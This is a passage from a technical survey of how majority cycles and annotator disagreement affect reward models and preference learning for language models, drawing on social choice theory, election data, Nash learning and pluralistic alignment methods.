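| A, B, C | Length and bluntness | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

For M, P and Q, adding bluntness to the features the reward sees turns all of the embedding loss into agreement cost. For A, B and C, it removes most of the excess loss. A small agreement cost remains because the gaps between those three replies add up to log 2 instead of zero, even though the replies don't form a majority cycle.

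Dong and colleagues prove that the mean squared error behind the embedding loss cannot rise as features become more detailed, if each new set of features keeps all the distinctions of the previous one. They also prove that the agreement cost is at least as large as a quantity based on how often random triples form cycles. But they show only that a lower bound on the frequency of cycles rises as features become more detailed, so the agreement cost itself may not rise at every step.

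They conclude that features can be too detailed as well as too coarse. In the table, however, adding bluntness never increases the excess loss, which suggests a more limited conclusion. More detailed features never increase this loss if training finds the best fit, because the reward model can always reproduce the old rewards without using the new details. The tradeoff is about where the loss comes from, and is not by itself a reason to prefer coarser features.

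### What the experiments found

Dong and colleagues tested the split on simulated annotators and three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (their rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (their comparisons of chatbots' answers in conversations). For the real datasets, they took the features from pretrained language encoders. They varied the number of feature dimensions, grouped items with identical features, and fitted one score to each group.

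In all four cases, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. Direct preference optimization gave the same pattern. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

The theory doesn't explain that last result. In the simulations, each set of features contained the previous one, so adding features could not raise the lowest possible total. Any increase must come from the fitting procedure, for example if gradient descent stopped before reaching the minimum. Fitting is also imperfect in practice, so smaller feature sets might still help, but the experiments don't separate that benefit from the effect of cycles. The researchers also didn't measure how well the rewards predicted new comparisons, where coarse features could further help by reducing overfitting.

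The paper also examines whether training the features and the reward together would find a good balance. In each round of its model, the developer fits the features and reward to the current responses, then multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so high-reward responses become more common in the next round's comparisons. If the features capture those responses' win rates poorly, the embedding error grows, and if those responses often form cycles, cycles become more common. Nothing in the procedure prevents either outcome. In a simulation of ten rounds, the embedding error and the total excess loss both grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the number of dimensions.

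The process can settle only when every response the model still produces has the same reward. Dong and colleagues call this outcome degenerate because the reward no longer ranks those responses. But a model that always gave the majority winner would also meet this condition, so settling there is not necessarily a failure. The result depends on starting each round's update from the latest model. A penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model would let the process settle while the rewards still differ.

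### Hiding a cycle does not settle it

When the features leave out bluntness, M and P get equal rewards, so reinforcement learning doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If the starting model gives M nine times as often as P, the trained model does too, even though two thirds of annotators prefer P. The agreement cost no longer reflects the annotators' disagreement, but the ratio depends only on the starting model.

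Coarse features also hide preferences that don't conflict. Two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, and preferences among A, B and C form no cycle, but a reward based on length alone cannot favor A. It also gives M the same reward as (100,3), an extremely blunt reply of the same length that all three groups consider far worse. A low agreement cost can therefore mean that annotators' preferences are compatible, or only that the features leave out what they disagree about. A developer has to check the original comparisons to tell which, including those between responses that the reward model cannot distinguish.

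## How many dimensions and majority cycles do real preference data contain?

The theory leaves open whether annotators disagree along more than one dimension and whether their majority preferences form cycles, so both have to be measured. Studies of language-model data mostly address the first question, while most of the evidence on cycles comes from elections.

### Two objectives in one dataset

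In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves has no input that identifies which criterion an annotator used.

Their method, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a distribution of rewards instead of one number. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and variance s²(y), and the predicted chance that y beats z is

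Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s²(y) + s²(z)))

A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values. In both versions, the *explained variance* r² is the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average s². A lower r² means that the rewards depend more on something other than the response.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², list version | Ordinary reward prefers the unsafe answer | Ordinary reward's accuracy on helpfulness |
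|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The fourth column covers prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The combined reward preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on a quarter of these prompts. Scoring each response by the first percentile of its distribution penalizes responses that the two objectives rate differently. In the list version, this scoring lowered the share to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

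Both versions detected the second objective without explicit information about it, but the researchers knew it was there because the dataset mixes two sets of instructions. The explained variance doesn't measure the number of dimensions, and annotators' momentary mistakes also lower it. The normal version can't reveal a majority cycle either, because it always predicts that a majority will prefer the response with the higher mean.

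### Dimensions that nobody specified in advance

Later studies tried to find the dimensions in the comparisons themselves. Chen and colleagues' PAL, the ideal-point reward model mentioned earlier, represents each person as a weighted average of K prototypes and learns the prototypes and everyone's weights together. It can then estimate a new user's weights from only a few comparisons, since the prototypes stay fixed.

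The number of prototypes, K, limits how much instability the model can represent. In one version of PAL, a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the person's weights are a mixture of the K prototypes' weights. With K = 2, each person is a point on a line between the two prototypes, and any two responses split that line at a single point. The median person is therefore always on the majority's side, so cycles are impossible with fewer than three prototypes.

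PAL was competitive with strong reward models on people's comparisons of summaries and of generated images. Chen and colleagues built a third test from artificial personas with known differences, because they found existing datasets contain little diversity. They attribute this to rigid instructions, which tell annotators what to value and so "wash away heterogeneity". Low disagreement in a dataset may therefore reflect the instructions more than the annotators' own preferences.

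Other methods also find several dimensions, but the number depends partly on the method. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) extracts orthogonal directions from ordinary binary comparisons and finds that they correspond to different human preferences. But principal component analysis returns such directions for almost any data, so their number doesn't show how many things people disagree about. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a language model writes reasons for preferring each side of a comparison and condenses them into a chosen number of named dimensions, which then serve as a common basis for modeling individuals. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models on six dimensions and finds that they often have difficulty capturing several at once.

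In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) more directly count the rankings behind human judgments from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people choose whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Their model assumes that each judgment comes from one of up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores and some random choices. The human judgments split into three rankings. One, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protects doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% follows neither pattern.

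Three rankings don't always produce a majority cycle. If people followed their rankings without mistakes, every majority vote would match the ranking with 59% of the weight. The other two rankings could still change which option has the highest Borda score, as the minority did in the color example.

### Why cycles can look inevitable

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if no vote is tied, a reward can agree with every majority exactly when there is no majority cycle. They also show that any cycle implies a cycle of three. In a longer cycle, the first response beats the second, which beats the third. If the third beats the first, those three form a cycle. Otherwise, dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle, and we can repeat this until three remain. We therefore only have to check triples to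 find out whether there is a cycle.

Their main theorem is that with at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The simplest version assumes that each annotator is equally likely to have any ranking of the responses. With three such annotators, the majority preferences over a given triple of responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be split into 10 triples that share no responses. These triples are independent, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 responses, this lower bound rises to 99.7%.

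Uniformly random rankings are a poor description of people, and Liu and colleagues also prove the result for a less restrictive model. Each response has a weight λ between two fixed positive limits, and each annotator independently builds a ranking from the top, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. But in this model an annotator prefers y to z with probability

λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(z))

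This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r(y) = log λ(y). One reward therefore fits the whole population perfectly, and the population has no cycles if the weights all differ. The theorem's cycles come from random sampling. When the panel size is fixed and there are enough responses, some close votes will form a cycle by chance. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, these cycles disappear as the number of annotators grows.

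The proof relies on independence, which spatial preferences violate. A person's opinions of similar responses are correlated, so an additional triple is not an independent chance for a cycle. A normally distributed population has no cycles, however many responses it compares. The three cover-letter groups do have cycles, and hiring more annotators doesn't remove them. We can't determine from the theorem which kind of population a developer has.

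### Cycles are rare in elections

*An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reported a majority cycle in a poll about whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister, and described it as the first found in a large electorate. A later review, *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox* (van Deemen, 2014), still called the practical importance of cycles unsettled.

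The largest study since then, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), found almost no majority cycles. It used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and their ratings were converted into rankings. All 212 parliamentary elections had a majority winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception, Peru in 2011, also had a majority winner once respondents were weighted to correct for underrepresented groups. Only 5 of 8,099 triples of parties or candidates formed a cycle.

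This was not because voters disagreed on only one dimension. A factor analysis, which looks for independent patterns in the ratings, found that 49% of the elections needed three dimensions and another 34% needed two.

The 2017 Dutch election shows why cycles are rare even when votes are close. Among 938 respondents, the centrist D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle in which the Greens beat the VVD, the VVD beats D66 and D66 beats the Greens. But only about 5% of respondents ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the only strict ranking that favors both reversals. Few people rank the party in the middle last, so the two reversals rarely happen together.

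Other collections of votes vary more. *BallotRank* (2026) covers American and Scottish elections as well as polls from a free online voting service. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports separate figures from the service's operator, Andrew Myers, for its nonpolitical polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) includes rankings of cities, where the "voters" are criteria for comparing them.

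| Votes | Share with a majority winner | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 538 US ranked-choice elections | 99.6% | *BallotRank* |
| 1,070 Scottish council elections | 98.7% | *BallotRank* |
| 22,309 online polls | 73.6% | *BallotRank* |
| Nonpolitical online polls, at least 10 votes | 83% | Electowiki |
| Nonpolitical online polls, at least 300 votes | 98.8% | Electowiki |
| City rankings | 37% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |

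A vote without a majority winner may have a tie instead of a cycle. Another 28% of the city rankings had an option that never lost but tied at least once. Small polls have more ties and more cycles that arise by chance. In simulations with normally distributed voters and ten candidates, *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) found that cycles virtually disappeared at 10,000 voters.

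The number of dimensions seems to matter less than how people and options are arranged. In the simulations of *Map of Elections* (2024), almost every election had a majority winner when voters and candidates were spread through a cube, whether it had 3 dimensions or 20. When they were placed on a circle or sphere, the number of majority contests won by the best candidate was among the lowest in the simulations. Voters on a circle are balanced around its center, where there is no candidate.

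For language models, finding no majority cycles among a few options is weak evidence about the whole response space, because the winner among those options can still lose to a response outside the list, as A does to (4,3). It is better evidence that rewards and majorities will usually agree when the compared responses are few and well separated. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, 93.4% of Borda winners were also majority winners.

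### When criteria or language models do the voting

Cycles may be more common when the voters are criteria, as in the city rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters that rank 23 language models on each of 57 subjects. In 51 subjects, they found at least one set of three measures that produced a cycle. This overstates how common cycles are, because a subject counts if even one of the 1,771 possible triples of models forms a cycle. They also found that adding one model could reverse the Borda order of two others in 44 subjects. These results matter for developers who score responses against a list of principles, because the principles may have no shared ordering like the left–right scale in politics.

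Even a single AI labeler can produce cycles. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks required judgment (Moral Machine dilemmas and jokes), and two were factual (city populations and the half-lives of isotopes). GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

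If a judge's choices come from one ranking plus random noise, they should satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*. This means that if the judge picks x over y and y over z, each at least half the time, it picks x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this condition more often than chance would explain in nearly all cases, and violations remained when the wording and order of the options were fixed. In most cases, a mixture of several rankings predicted held-out comparisons as well as or better than a single ranking.

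Multiple rankings don't always reflect multiple sets of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which is a factual inconsistency. The number of rankings also varied widely between models and tasks. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on three of the tasks, but jokes required about three. Chawla and colleagues caution that correlated errors could look like separate rankings, and nobody has independently confirmed that the rankings correspond to anything inside the models. But the pattern of choices alone is enough to cause problems for reward training, so a developer who replaces a diverse group of annotators with one AI judge may still be aggregating conflicting rankings.

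### Does Euclidean distance describe real preferences?

A spatial model with enough dimensions can fit any data. Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier showed that any set of strict rankings of A options fits a Euclidean model with A − 1 dimensions, according to *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022). If annotators rank four responses to a prompt, a perfect fit in three dimensions is therefore guaranteed and is not evidence for the model.

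With few dimensions, the model cannot fit some sets of rankings. For example, the rankings that produce the cycle of M, P and Q fit in a plane but not on a line. Thorburn and colleagues prove that when there are many people and options but few dimensions, almost no random set of rankings fits. Real preferences are less random than the rankings in this result or in Liu and colleagues' first theorem. In Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, distance on a left–right scale alone explained about half of the variance in party ratings. Allowing for differences between individuals and elections raised this to 83%.

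Even if preferences are spatial, Euclidean distance may be the wrong measure. Thorburn and colleagues cite an analysis by Marc Henry and Ismaël Mourifié suggesting that the Euclidean model is inconsistent with real voting data. They also cite several works that favor *city-block distance*, the sum of the differences on each axis.

The choice of distance measure changes the result in the cover-letter example. With city-block distance, group B is 12 units from A and 11 from (4,3), so it still prefers (4,3). But group C is 9 units from A and 10 from (4,3), so it now sides with group A, and A beats every other response. Group B gains from a move away from A only if bluntness rises by more than length, and group C gains only if length rises by more than bluntness, so no move benefits both. Under Euclidean distance some moves do, because a small departure from an ideal length or bluntness adds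 very little to the distance.

A developer could test this by fitting each distance separately to some of the comparisons and seeing which predicts the rest better. PAL's accuracy doesn't settle the question, because its neural network can reshape the space until Euclidean distance works.

### Measuring whether the top response is stable

A developer doesn't need a spatial model to test the stability of a reward's top response. For two responses y and z,

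Borda(y) − Borda(z) = Σ_w D(w) [P(y≻w) − P(z≻w)]

where w runs over all compared responses, including y and z themselves. If z has a higher win rate than y against some opponent w, a distribution that draws w often enough will put z ahead. If no such opponent exists, y never falls behind z. A response therefore keeps the highest score under every D exactly when no rival does better than it against any opponent.

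This test is stricter than checking for cycles. The color example has no cycle, but blue fails because red does better against green. Response A passes among A, B and C, but fails once the comparison includes (4,3). This is because (4,3) wins 67% of its votes against A, while A only ties with itself. Strong stochastic transitivity is the same test applied to the whole ranking. When it holds, the reward follows the majority order whatever D is.

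The test requires several judgments of every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, which many public datasets lack. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in some datasets with diverse annotators, each person rates a different set of responses. A dataset with only two responses per prompt can't contain a cycle. The MT-Bench analysis described earlier measured how badly one score per response fits, which is related to cycles but is not a count of them.

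It also matters who judges which pairs. Suppose a developer draws five annotators at random from the three cover-letter groups.

| | A, B, C (no real cycle) | M, P, Q (real cycle) |
|---|---|---|
| Five different annotators for each pair | 17% show a cycle | 50% show a cycle |
| The same five annotators for all pairs | 0% | 37% |

Using the same people removes the false cycles in this example, but five people are too few to find the real cycle reliably. With 31 people, it would appear 92% of the time.

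Annotators should also be able to report that they can't decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting family. When these conflict, a forced choice may be arbitrary, yet it looks the same in the data as a firm preference. In their simulations, letting people report conflict or indifference considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

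Finally, the comparisons need to include responses that the current model rarely produces. A developer could estimate annotators' ideal points, generate responses near the mean of those points and between any clusters, and have people compare these with the response that the reward scores highest.

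## Does replacing the single reward remove the arbitrariness?

A majority prefers P = (0,3) to M = (4,3), Q = (2,0) to P, and M to Q, but a reward model has to rank the three responses in some order or score them as tied. The annotators' preferences don't determine the ranking, so it depends on the comparison distribution D. Some newer methods avoid imposing one order by choosing among responses at random or by keeping several rewards.

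### Lotteries that no rival beats

A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution p over responses that does at least as well as any other distribution q in an average vote:

Σ_y Σ_z p(y) q(z) P(y≻z) ≥ ½ for every q

Such a lottery always exists when the list of responses is finite. It is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a response and the annotators vote between the two responses.

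*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. Developers train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the share of annotators who prefer the first, without scoring either response individually. They then train the language model against versions of itself to approach a policy that no other policy beats on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that, without the penalty for diverging from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery.

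If there is a majority winner, the lottery always picks it, so in the color example it picks blue, whereas the standard reward favors red. The lottery gives M, P and Q a probability of one third each. Against this mixture, P gets 2/3 of the votes when paired with M, 1/3 with Q and 1/2 with itself, for an average of 1/2. M and Q also average 1/2.

The lottery depends on the win rates and the list of responses, but not on how often D draws each response. Adding a response that wins less than half of its votes against the lottery doesn't change the lottery. The first three responses in this table are the ones that changed the Borda winner earlier.

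| Added response | Its win rate against the lottery | New lottery (one third each) | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8,8) | 33% | M, P, Q | M |
| (−6,6) | 22% | M, P, Q | P |
| (1,−2) | 33% | M, P, Q | Q |
| (2,2.1) | 56% | M, Q, (2,2.1) | Q and (2,2.1) tie |

The last response beats both M and P, so it replaces P in the lottery. It seems reasonable for a strong new option to change the result, but the lottery therefore still depends on which good responses somebody thought to include.

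### Near-duplicates and unpopular compromises

Halpern and colleagues note that exact duplicates do no harm to a maximal lottery, but near-duplicates can change it however similar they are. Suppose the list is M, P, Q and (2,2). The reply (2,2) loses to M because group C is slightly closer to M (squared distance 52 against 53), and (2,2) gets no probability. If we add the nearly identical reply (2,2.1), group C prefers it to M, and P drops out of the lottery. A trivial edit can therefore change the model's behavior a lot if annotators notice every small difference.

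Comparing the lottery over M, P and Q with their average, the reply (2,2), also shows a drawback of choosing at random. Here is each group's squared distance from (2,2), alongside its expected squared distance under the lottery.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery over M, P and Q | 12.7 | 108.7 | 57.7 |
| (2,2) every time | 8 | 104 | 53 |

If utility is minus squared distance, every group prefers (2,2) to the lottery. But (2,2) wins only 44% of the votes against the lottery, because votes don't reflect how much each group gains or loses. With this utility, every group also prefers the average of any other mixture to the mixture itself, though a reply halfway between two good replies may not be good in practice.

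A lottery can also look arbitrary to someone who asks the model only once, because a random draw determines the reply's length and tone. The lottery is fair across many requests, since each group has an equal chance of getting its first, second or third choice among M, P and Q.

The lottery's probabilities also don't follow average utility. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If annotators follow the logistic model with η = 0.1, M beats Q by much more than P beats M or Q beats P, so the lottery gives P 64%, Q 21% and M 16%, even though P has the lowest average utility. The standard reward ranks M first when D draws the three equally often, so it achieves higher average utility here than Nash learning, although Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee.

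### What practical Nash methods preserve

In practice, Nash learning also penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model, so the result again depends partly on what the starting model does. Suppose the starting model gives M half of the time and P and Q a quarter each, and the penalty is 0.2 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With error-free annotators, the equilibrium is about 47% M, 31% P and 22% Q instead of one third each.

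Stopping early has a similar effect. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) analyzes a procedure that repeatedly improves the model against its own previous version. The first step is the same as ordinary reward training in which each response's reward is its average preference against the starting model's outputs, essentially a Borda score. In the example, this step gives about 49%, 30% and 20%. Cycles affect the result only from the second step on. If the cyclic part of the preferences is small, two steps capture most of its effect.

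The preference model can introduce errors too. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked how accurate it has to be. To find a majority winner, it only has to predict correctly which response the majority prefers in each pair, and give exactly 1/2 when a response is compared with itself. When there is no majority winner, a natural requirement is to choose only from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside it. For preference models whose predictions are a continuous function of the true win rates near 1/2, this also requires the predictions for y over z and for z over y to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee this.

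For example, suppose three responses form a cycle with two-to-one majorities, and each beats a fourth by 51% to 49%. If the preference model predicts 60% for each win in the cycle and 30% for each loss, each response in the cycle averages 47% against all three, including itself. If the model predicts 48% for the fourth response against each of them, the equilibrium policy always picks the fourth, even though a majority prefers each of the others to it. Developers can prevent this by averaging the predictions from the two orders of each pair, so that they add up to 1.

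For the cover-letter groups, however, staying in the Smith set guarantees very little. If we add the reply (8,8) to M, P and Q, it enters the Smith set because it beats Q, even though every group prefers M to it. If every point in the plane is a possible reply, McKelvey's theorem implies that the Smith set contains all of them.

### Lotteries over the whole space

The uncovered set gives a tighter limit. *Bounds for Mixed Strategy Equilibria and the Spatial Model of Elections* (Banks, Duggan and Le Breton, 1998) studies two candidates who choose positions in a space and may randomize. It proves that in any equilibrium, both choose only positions in the uncovered set. McKelvey claimed this in 1986, but his proof contained an error. For the three groups, the uncovered set fills almost the whole triangle ABC, so the result rules out little.

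Banks and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists. This is hard to prove because a tiny change in a candidate's position can flip a whole group's vote, which makes the candidates' payoffs jump. Duggan and Jackson (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium and Deep Covering in Multidimensional Electoral Competition*, prove that an equilibrium exists if indifferent voters can break ties in any way, instead of tossing a fair coin. They add that Duggan had already proved existence with fair coins for three voters.

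If annotators make mistakes as the logistic model describes, win rates change smoothly with the response, so an equilibrium exists on any closed and bounded set of responses. Banks and colleagues' theorem still applies, but Nash learning depends on the size of each majority, so response A covers response B only if A beats B and gets at least as large a vote share as B against every opponent. This condition is harder to meet than one that considers only which response wins, so the theorem rules out fewer responses.

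### Keeping several rewards

Another approach keeps the disagreement instead of resolving it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a small weighted ensemble of reward models. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses y and z, the weighted share of reward models that score y above z equals the share of annotators who prefer y. For the cover-letter groups, three equally weighted rewards that peak at A, B and C respectively are perfectly calibrated.

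An ensemble doesn't need a reward for every annotator. If we used the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators as rewards, the expected squared error in each win rate would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 rewards would typically give a win rate within 10 percentage points of the true one. The researchers can't observe anyone's full preferences, so they add one reward at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, two to four rewards matched annotators' vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward could. But this comparison treats a single reward as predicting that everyone sides with the majority. The probabilities from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward might come closer to the vote shares.

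Nor do the rewards have to match real groups of people. In both of these populations, every pair of responses splits 50–50.

| | Half of the annotators rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| First population | *a*, *b*, *c* | *c*, *b*, *a* |
| Second population | *b*, *a*, *c* | *c*, *a*, *b* |

An ensemble that fits one population perfectly also fits the other, even though no one in the first population likes *b* best and no one in the second likes *a* best.

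Developers can train a separate model on each reward, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. For the cover-letter groups, picking at random would produce each group's ideal reply a third of the time. The expected squared distances from the ideal would be 75, 123 and 102 for groups A, B and C, compared with 25, 73 and 52 if everyone gets M. Every group would be worse off by 50, despite sometimes getting its ideal reply.

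Personalized rewards avoid this loss when each user can have a different answer. These methods, including PAL, usually give each person their own weights on a few shared rewards. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new user's weights. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can reinforce people's existing views.

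If everyone must get the same answer, someone still has to combine the personalized rewards. Freedman has a jury of these rewards rank candidate responses and then applies a voting rule, mainly instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes. Freedman chose it because adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the outcome if jurors rank them together.

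If a jury with one member from each cover-letter group votes on candidates A, B, C and M, instant-runoff voting eliminates M first, because M is nobody's favorite. The winner is then A or C, depending on how the rule breaks a three-way tie. Borda count and Copeland's rule both choose M, which every juror ranks second. In Freedman's simulations, the voting rule and the makeup of the jury could also substantially affect the outcome. These choices are at least visible, so people can examine and dispute them.

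### Giving each group its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. They object that when people split 50.1% to 49.9%, both reward training and Nash learning give all the probability to the response the majority prefers.

Pairwise data give an upper limit on these shares but can't determine them exactly, as the two populations above show. Everyone whose favorite is y votes for y against every rival, so their share can't exceed y's lowest win rate, u(y). Kim and colleagues therefore give y the probability u(y) / Σ_z u(z).

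For A, B and C, the lowest win rates are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, even though each reply is the favorite of one third of annotators. Adding M, which is nobody's favorite, gives M a probability of 40% and A, B and C 20% each. If we instead add a duplicate of A, and annotators split evenly between the two copies, their combined probability is 60%, compared with 50% for A alone.

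Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. It gave every movie at least 49% of its proportional share, while reward training and Nash learning gave some people's favorites zero probability. But its choices beat a randomly chosen movie only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward training and 77% for Nash learning. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every response some fraction of its proportional share and always choose the majority winner. They also prove that, with m possible responses, no method using only pairwise data can always guarantee more than 2/m of that share, which is close to zero for a language model because it has countless possible responses.

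### Stating the objective and asking for more

A developer could instead decide openly how to weigh people's interests and collect the data this requires. Even if the cover-letter groups' ideal points are known, three common objectives lead to different replies. For the product of utilities, we use the earlier scale, on which utility falls from 1 at the ideal point to 0 at a squared distance of 225.

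| Objective | Reply | Squared distance to A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | (4, 3) | 25 | 73 | 52 |
| Highest product of utilities | (4.4, 3.1) | 29 | 67 | 55 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | (6, 4.5) | 56 | 56 | 56 |

None of these replies depends on D, but the last two depend on where we set zero utility for each group, which we can't infer from people's choices.

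The amount of data the developer needs depends on the objective. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Under this assumption, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to measure how unequally people fare. Two comparisons per person, or one in which people also report how strongly they prefer a response, can identify the whole distribution of preferences. If people make no mistakes, doubling someone's utilities changes none of their choices, so any such result has to assume how much each person counts.

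The two populations above show why a second comparison helps. In the first, half of the annotators prefer *a* to *b* and also *b* to *c*, while in the second, nobody does. We can see this only by linking two answers from the same person. Asking people to pick the best of three also distinguishes the populations, because nobody picks *b* in the first and half do in the second.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies best-of-three choices when people's utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution. Pairwise choices don't contain enough information to determine how utilities for different responses are correlated, but best-of-three choices do. With three responses, for instance, pairwise comparisons give three win rates, but there are four unknown quantities even after fixing the scale and zero point.

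The distribution of people's ideal points is unusually easy to recover when preferences are Euclidean, meaning that each person prefers the response closer to their ideal point. Each vote between two responses shows what share of the ideal points lies on each side of a line, and the shares for all possible lines determine the whole distribution. If annotators make no mistakes and the developer knows every response's position, one comparison per person is enough to recover it, given sufficient people and pairs. But the distance measure must also be right, because the same votes would imply different ideal points under city-block distance.

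Best-of-three choices don't always suffice either. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) shows that two different mixtures of preferences over four responses can produce identical data on every pair and every set of three. For example, suppose half of one population ranks the responses *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and half ranks them *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*, while half of another ranks them *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* and half ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*. We can't distinguish these populations by asking about any three responses, but we can by asking each person to compare both *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*.
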